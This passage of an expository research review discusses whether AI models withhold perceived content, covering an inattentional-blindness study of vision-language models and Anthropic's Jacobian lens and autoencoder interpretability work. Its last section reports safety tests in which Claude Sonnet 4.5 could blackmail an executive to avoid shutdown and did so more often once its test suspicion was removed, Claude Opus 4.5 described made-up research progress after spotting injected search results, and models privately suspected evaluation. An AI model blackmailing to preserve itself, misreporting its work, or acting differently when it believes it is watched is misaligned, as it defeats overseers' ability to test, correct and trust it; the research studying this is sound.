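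Research on human vision has the same gap between what can be decoded and what people report. Mei and colleagues decoded images from the brain activity of people who had not consciously seen them (*Informative neural representations of unseen contents during higher-order processing in human brains and deep artificial networks*, 2022). Ritchie and colleagues argue in *Decoding the Brain* (2019) that decoding content doesn't establish that the brain represents it, because a classifier may rely on patterns the brain doesn't use.

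In *blindsight*, people with damage to the primary visual cortex deny seeing objects in part of their visual field but guess facts about them better than chance. Many researchers take this as evidence of unconscious vision. Phillips argues that these people may have weak conscious vision and be cautious about calling it seeing. In signal detection theory, they would have a high criterion for answering "yes".

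A VLM that denies seeing a distant pedestrian might also have weak evidence and a high criterion for reporting one. Showing it two streets and asking which one contains a pedestrian would remove the option of saying "no". If it chose correctly for pedestrians it had denied seeing, the content would be available to at least one kind of report. The original denial could still be cautious rather than dishonest.

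### Changing the question

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested models' behaviour by changing the question. The design copies experiments on *inattentional blindness*, in which people busy with one task fail to notice something obvious. In one, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that the experimenters had added.

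Shin made 48 pictures by adding a yellow star or a faint translucent disc to the left or right side of 12 chest images. Shin then tested four models on each picture with two separate instructions. One was to count the pairs of ribs carefully, and the other was to describe everything visible, including anything unexpected or artificial. Two language models judged whether each response mentioned the added object.

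A second experiment used 64 written radiology cases. Each described a lung nodule and an unrelated critical finding, such as a tension pneumothorax (a collapsed lung that puts dangerous pressure on the heart). Shin asked the models either for a detailed work-up of the nodule or for all clinically significant findings. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model mentioned the star or the critical finding while doing the narrower task.

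| Model | Star, while counting ribs | Critical finding, during nodule work-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54 | 48 |

Under the open instruction, the models mentioned the star in 79% to 96% of pictures and the critical finding in nearly every case. The results for the faint disc were similar. Neither OpenAI model mentioned it while counting, and even Sonnet mentioned it only 70% of the time.

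Models also sometimes reported objects that weren't there. On pictures with nothing added, GPT-4o reported an artificial object 36% of the time under the open instruction, while the Claude models did so at most 18% of the time. Some of GPT-4o's correct reports may have been lucky guesses. But all four models mentioned an object more often when there was one, so guessing alone doesn't explain the results. The picture set also included two pairs of duplicates and two images that weren't X-rays, but leaving these out didn't reverse any of the comparisons.

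For each picture, Shin defines the inattentional gap as

gap = R_open − R_task

where R is 1 if the model reports the object and 0 if it doesn't. The average includes only pictures for which R_open is 1, to exclude objects that the model can't report at all. This selection can create a gap by itself. Suppose a model mentions the star in a random 80% of its responses, whatever the instruction. Among the pictures where it mentioned the star when asked openly, it would still omit the star 20% of the time while counting, which gives a gap of 0.2 without any suppression. Chance of this kind can't explain a fall from nearly every picture to none, but it could inflate smaller gaps.

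The models could report the object when asked suitably, but the results don't show that it was available to report while they were counting. Besides widening the task, the open instruction prompted the models to search for artificial objects, which could have led them to extract information they would otherwise have ignored. The models are closed, so outsiders can't examine their activations to check.

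A rib count that leaves out the star is also not a denial that the model saw it. In the human experiments, people say afterwards that they didn't notice the gorilla, which is why psychologists call it blindness. Shin argues that following instructions isn't a rival explanation, because an instruction also causes the human failures. The comparison of causes is fair, but the study scored omissions rather than answers to a later question about what the models had seen.

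Another of Shin's experiments suggests that the scope of the answer matters. When the models were asked a single narrow question about the nodule, their responses averaged 189 characters and almost never mentioned the critical finding. With three questions, responses averaged 1,046 characters and Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned the finding 88% of the time, though the OpenAI models still never did. Losing the information wouldn't explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned the finding when asked more questions about the nodule.

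Newer models varied too. Under the narrow instructions, GPT-5 never mentioned the critical finding in the responses Shin could score, and Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it at most 9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96% of cases, including 96% when the prompt forbade any other finding or safety warning. Shin suggests that developers may differ in how much weight they give in training to following instructions and to reporting dangers, but doesn't test this.

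### The Jacobian lens

To tell whether a model was already poised to report some content, we need a readout of what the model is disposed to say, in addition to what a classifier can learn from its activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a paper from Anthropic, introduces the *Jacobian lens* for this purpose.

Unlike the logit lens, the Jacobian lens multiplies an intermediate activation by a matrix J, which differs from layer to layer, before applying the output layer:

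probabilities = softmax(W·LN(J·h))

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the activation at one position in an intermediate layer, and h_final is the last layer's activation at that position or a later one. Each entry of J measures how much one coordinate of h_final changes, on average, when one coordinate of h changes slightly. For example, suppose raising a coordinate of h by 0.1 raises a coordinate of h_final by 0.05 in one prompt and by 0.15 in another. The ratios are 0.5 and 1.5, so the entry would be their average, 1. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over positions in 1,000 prompts.

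If J left every vector unchanged, the formula would be the logit lens. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers, but in earlier layers the Jacobian lens often gives readable results where the logit lens doesn't. In roughly the first third of the network, the Jacobian lens's readings are mostly noise too.

Researchers fit the tuned lens to predict the model's output, whereas J measures the effects of changing an activation. J averages these effects over later positions and many contexts, so the lens based on it can detect a word the model would tend to say if the occasion arose, even if it isn't about to say it.

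The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction in activation space. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 of these directions were typically active above chance at any one position. Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the set of activations that a few of these directions can combine to form. They compare it to the *global workspace*, a small shared channel in one theory of the brain. According to that theory, information becomes conscious when the channel broadcasts it to many specialised processes.

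The J-space accounted for no more than 10% of the variance in the activations at any layer. Most of what a model encodes, and so most of what a probe could find, lies outside the J-space.

### Separating reportable content from the rest

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space drives reports by exchanging one concept for another. In one experiment, they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". They then changed the activations as follows:

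h′ = h + (a − b)(v_rugby − v_soccer)

The vectors v are the lens directions for the two words, and a and b are the amounts of "Soccer" and "Rugby" in h. If a is 3 and b is 0.5, the exchange leaves 0.5 of "Soccer" and 3 of "Rugby" and doesn't change the rest of the activation. After the exchange, the model said it had thought of rugby.

The researchers made concept vectors by Lindsey's method and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6% to 7% of a typical vector's variance. They rescaled both parts to the same size and repeated the exchange with each. The inside part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part. When they stopped the outside part from affecting the relevant J-space directions in later layers, its success rate fell to zero.

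The lens selects directions for their effect on the model's words, so adding the direction for "Rugby" should make the model more likely to say "Rugby", whether or not it had thought of the sport. This makes the result less surprising. Experiments avoid this problem when the exchanged word isn't the answer. In one example, the question was how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and exchanging it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 such questions, the J-space part of a probe for the unstated concept redirected 61% of the answers. The part outside the J-space redirected 28%, or 6% when the researchers kept it from re-entering the J-space.

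Another experiment separated tasks that depend on reportable content from those that don't. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in its language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. Results were similar across eight passages.

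The lens showed the language's name about equally often in all of these tasks, including those that the exchange didn't affect. So even if "pedestrian" appeared in the lens just before a model answered "No", researchers would still have to change the corresponding direction to find out whether the answer depended on it.

A model can use content without holding it in reportable form, and the clearest case is the length of a line of text. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with regular line breaks, it broke its own lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet the lens showed no numbers, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties didn't move the breaks. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. They found this pattern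 across eleven passages.

A question can therefore make content reportable that wasn't before. This could have happened with Shin's star, which the models might have processed while counting ribs without having it ready to report. So a correct answer to a second question is weaker evidence of withholding than a reading of the activations from the run in which the model denied perceiving the content.

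Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens with injected concepts. They added the direction for "lightning" while the model read a question about implanted thoughts, and the model later named lightning as the thought. It didn't mention lightning earlier in its reply, so the injection hadn't simply made it say the word at every opportunity. But the model had already claimed to detect a thought before naming lightning, so this tests whether it can identify a concept, not whether it notices an injection.

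About 1% of the attention heads in the middle layers were especially effective at copying J-space content between positions. Switching off these heads reduced the rate at which the model reported an injected concept from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads in the same layers didn't reduce it. So a concept can be present at an earlier position but not reach the answer because the model doesn't copy it forward.

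The lens can miss concepts, so its failure to find one doesn't show that the model couldn't report it. Like the logit lens, it is limited to single tokens, and it lists concepts without showing how they relate. "Pedestrian" and "left" could both appear without showing whether the pedestrian is on the left or walking that way. Gurnee and colleagues also found readings they couldn't interpret. In a further test with countries, months, animals and number words, swapping lens directions produced the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, with poor results for number words.

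### Reservations about the workspace

Anthropic invited comments from the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the modern version of global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they call the work a landmark but question how closely the J-space matches the human workspace.

One doubt is whether models show anything like *ignition*, the sudden and widespread rise in brain activity that occurs when a stimulus is strong enough for a person to become aware of it. Dehaene and Naccache wanted evidence that content enters the J-space in this all-or-nothing way. Gurnee and colleagues later mixed the input vectors for two countries in varying proportions. Activations in early layers followed the proportions fairly smoothly, but from about 38% of the way through the network, they switched sharply between one country and the other.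 Dehaene and Naccache welcome this result but do not yet consider ignition fully demonstrated.

They also propose showing a multimodal model images at different levels of contrast. This would help researchers study denials, since they could check whether "pedestrian" enters the J-space at the same contrast at which the model starts to report a pedestrian. If the word entered at a lower contrast, the model would still say "No" between the two contrasts, even though the content was in a reportable form.

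The 25 active directions in the J-space often describe the same thing. When the model read lists of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of them at a time across the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. This weakens Dehaene and Naccache's objection that the J-space's capacity seems too large compared with human working memory, which typically holds three or four items.

Other differences are harder to resolve with more experiments on the same models. The theory predicts specialised workspace neurons with long connections, but the J-space shares its units with the rest of the network. Signals in the brain circulate through loops that sustain a thought, while a transformer processes each token in a single pass. Dehaene and Naccache accept that successive layers and generated text may partly make up for the lack of loops. They also point out that Claude has no body and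 no lasting memory of its conversations, so it probably lacks a continuous sense of self.

These reservations matter more for consciousness than for honesty. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, acknowledges that the experiments don't show whether Claude can feel anything. But content can be available for a report without being conscious. For honesty, it matters more whether the results hold in other models. Anthropic says that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research on language models at Google DeepMind, replicated some of them in an open-weight model.

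### Unspoken suspicions in Claude

The case closest to withheld perception in Gurnee and colleagues' study is a safety test of Claude Opus 4.5. The model searched for interpretability research, and the tester returned invented results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. Opus ignored them and described made-up research progress. While Opus was reading the results, the lens showed words such as "fake", "injection" and "fraud".

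Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model recognised an attempt to manipulate it and left the results out for that reason. The reading, which comes from the same conversation as the omission, makes this plausible. But they describe no test of whether Opus mentions the results once those words are removed, so the reason for the omission is less certain than the recognition.

In another test, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the scenario. When the researchers removed these and related directions, the share of runs in which the model's reasoning described the scenario as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. The suspicion was therefore available to both the model's reports and its decisions, although the model had usually reported it before the directions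 were removed.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a readout that produces sentences instead of single words. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written explanation, another tries to rebuild the activation from that text, and training rewards explanations that allow an accurate reconstruction. Applied to Claude Opus 4.6, the method found signs that the model suspected a test in 16% of runs of an evaluation for destructive coding, though the model never said so. The rate was 26% for a set of ordinary programming problems and below 1% for conversations with real users. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) counted a run if any one of 50 sampled explanations suggested awareness of a test, so a single mistaken explanation was enough to count a run. The low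 rate for real conversations suggests that such mistakes were rare there, but they could be more common in text that resembles an exam. Anthropic warns that the explanations sometimes invent details and that claims about a model's reasoning are harder to check than claims about its input. An explanation that mentions a test is therefore evidence that the activations encoded a suspicion, but showing that Claude could have reported it requires an intervention or a direct question.
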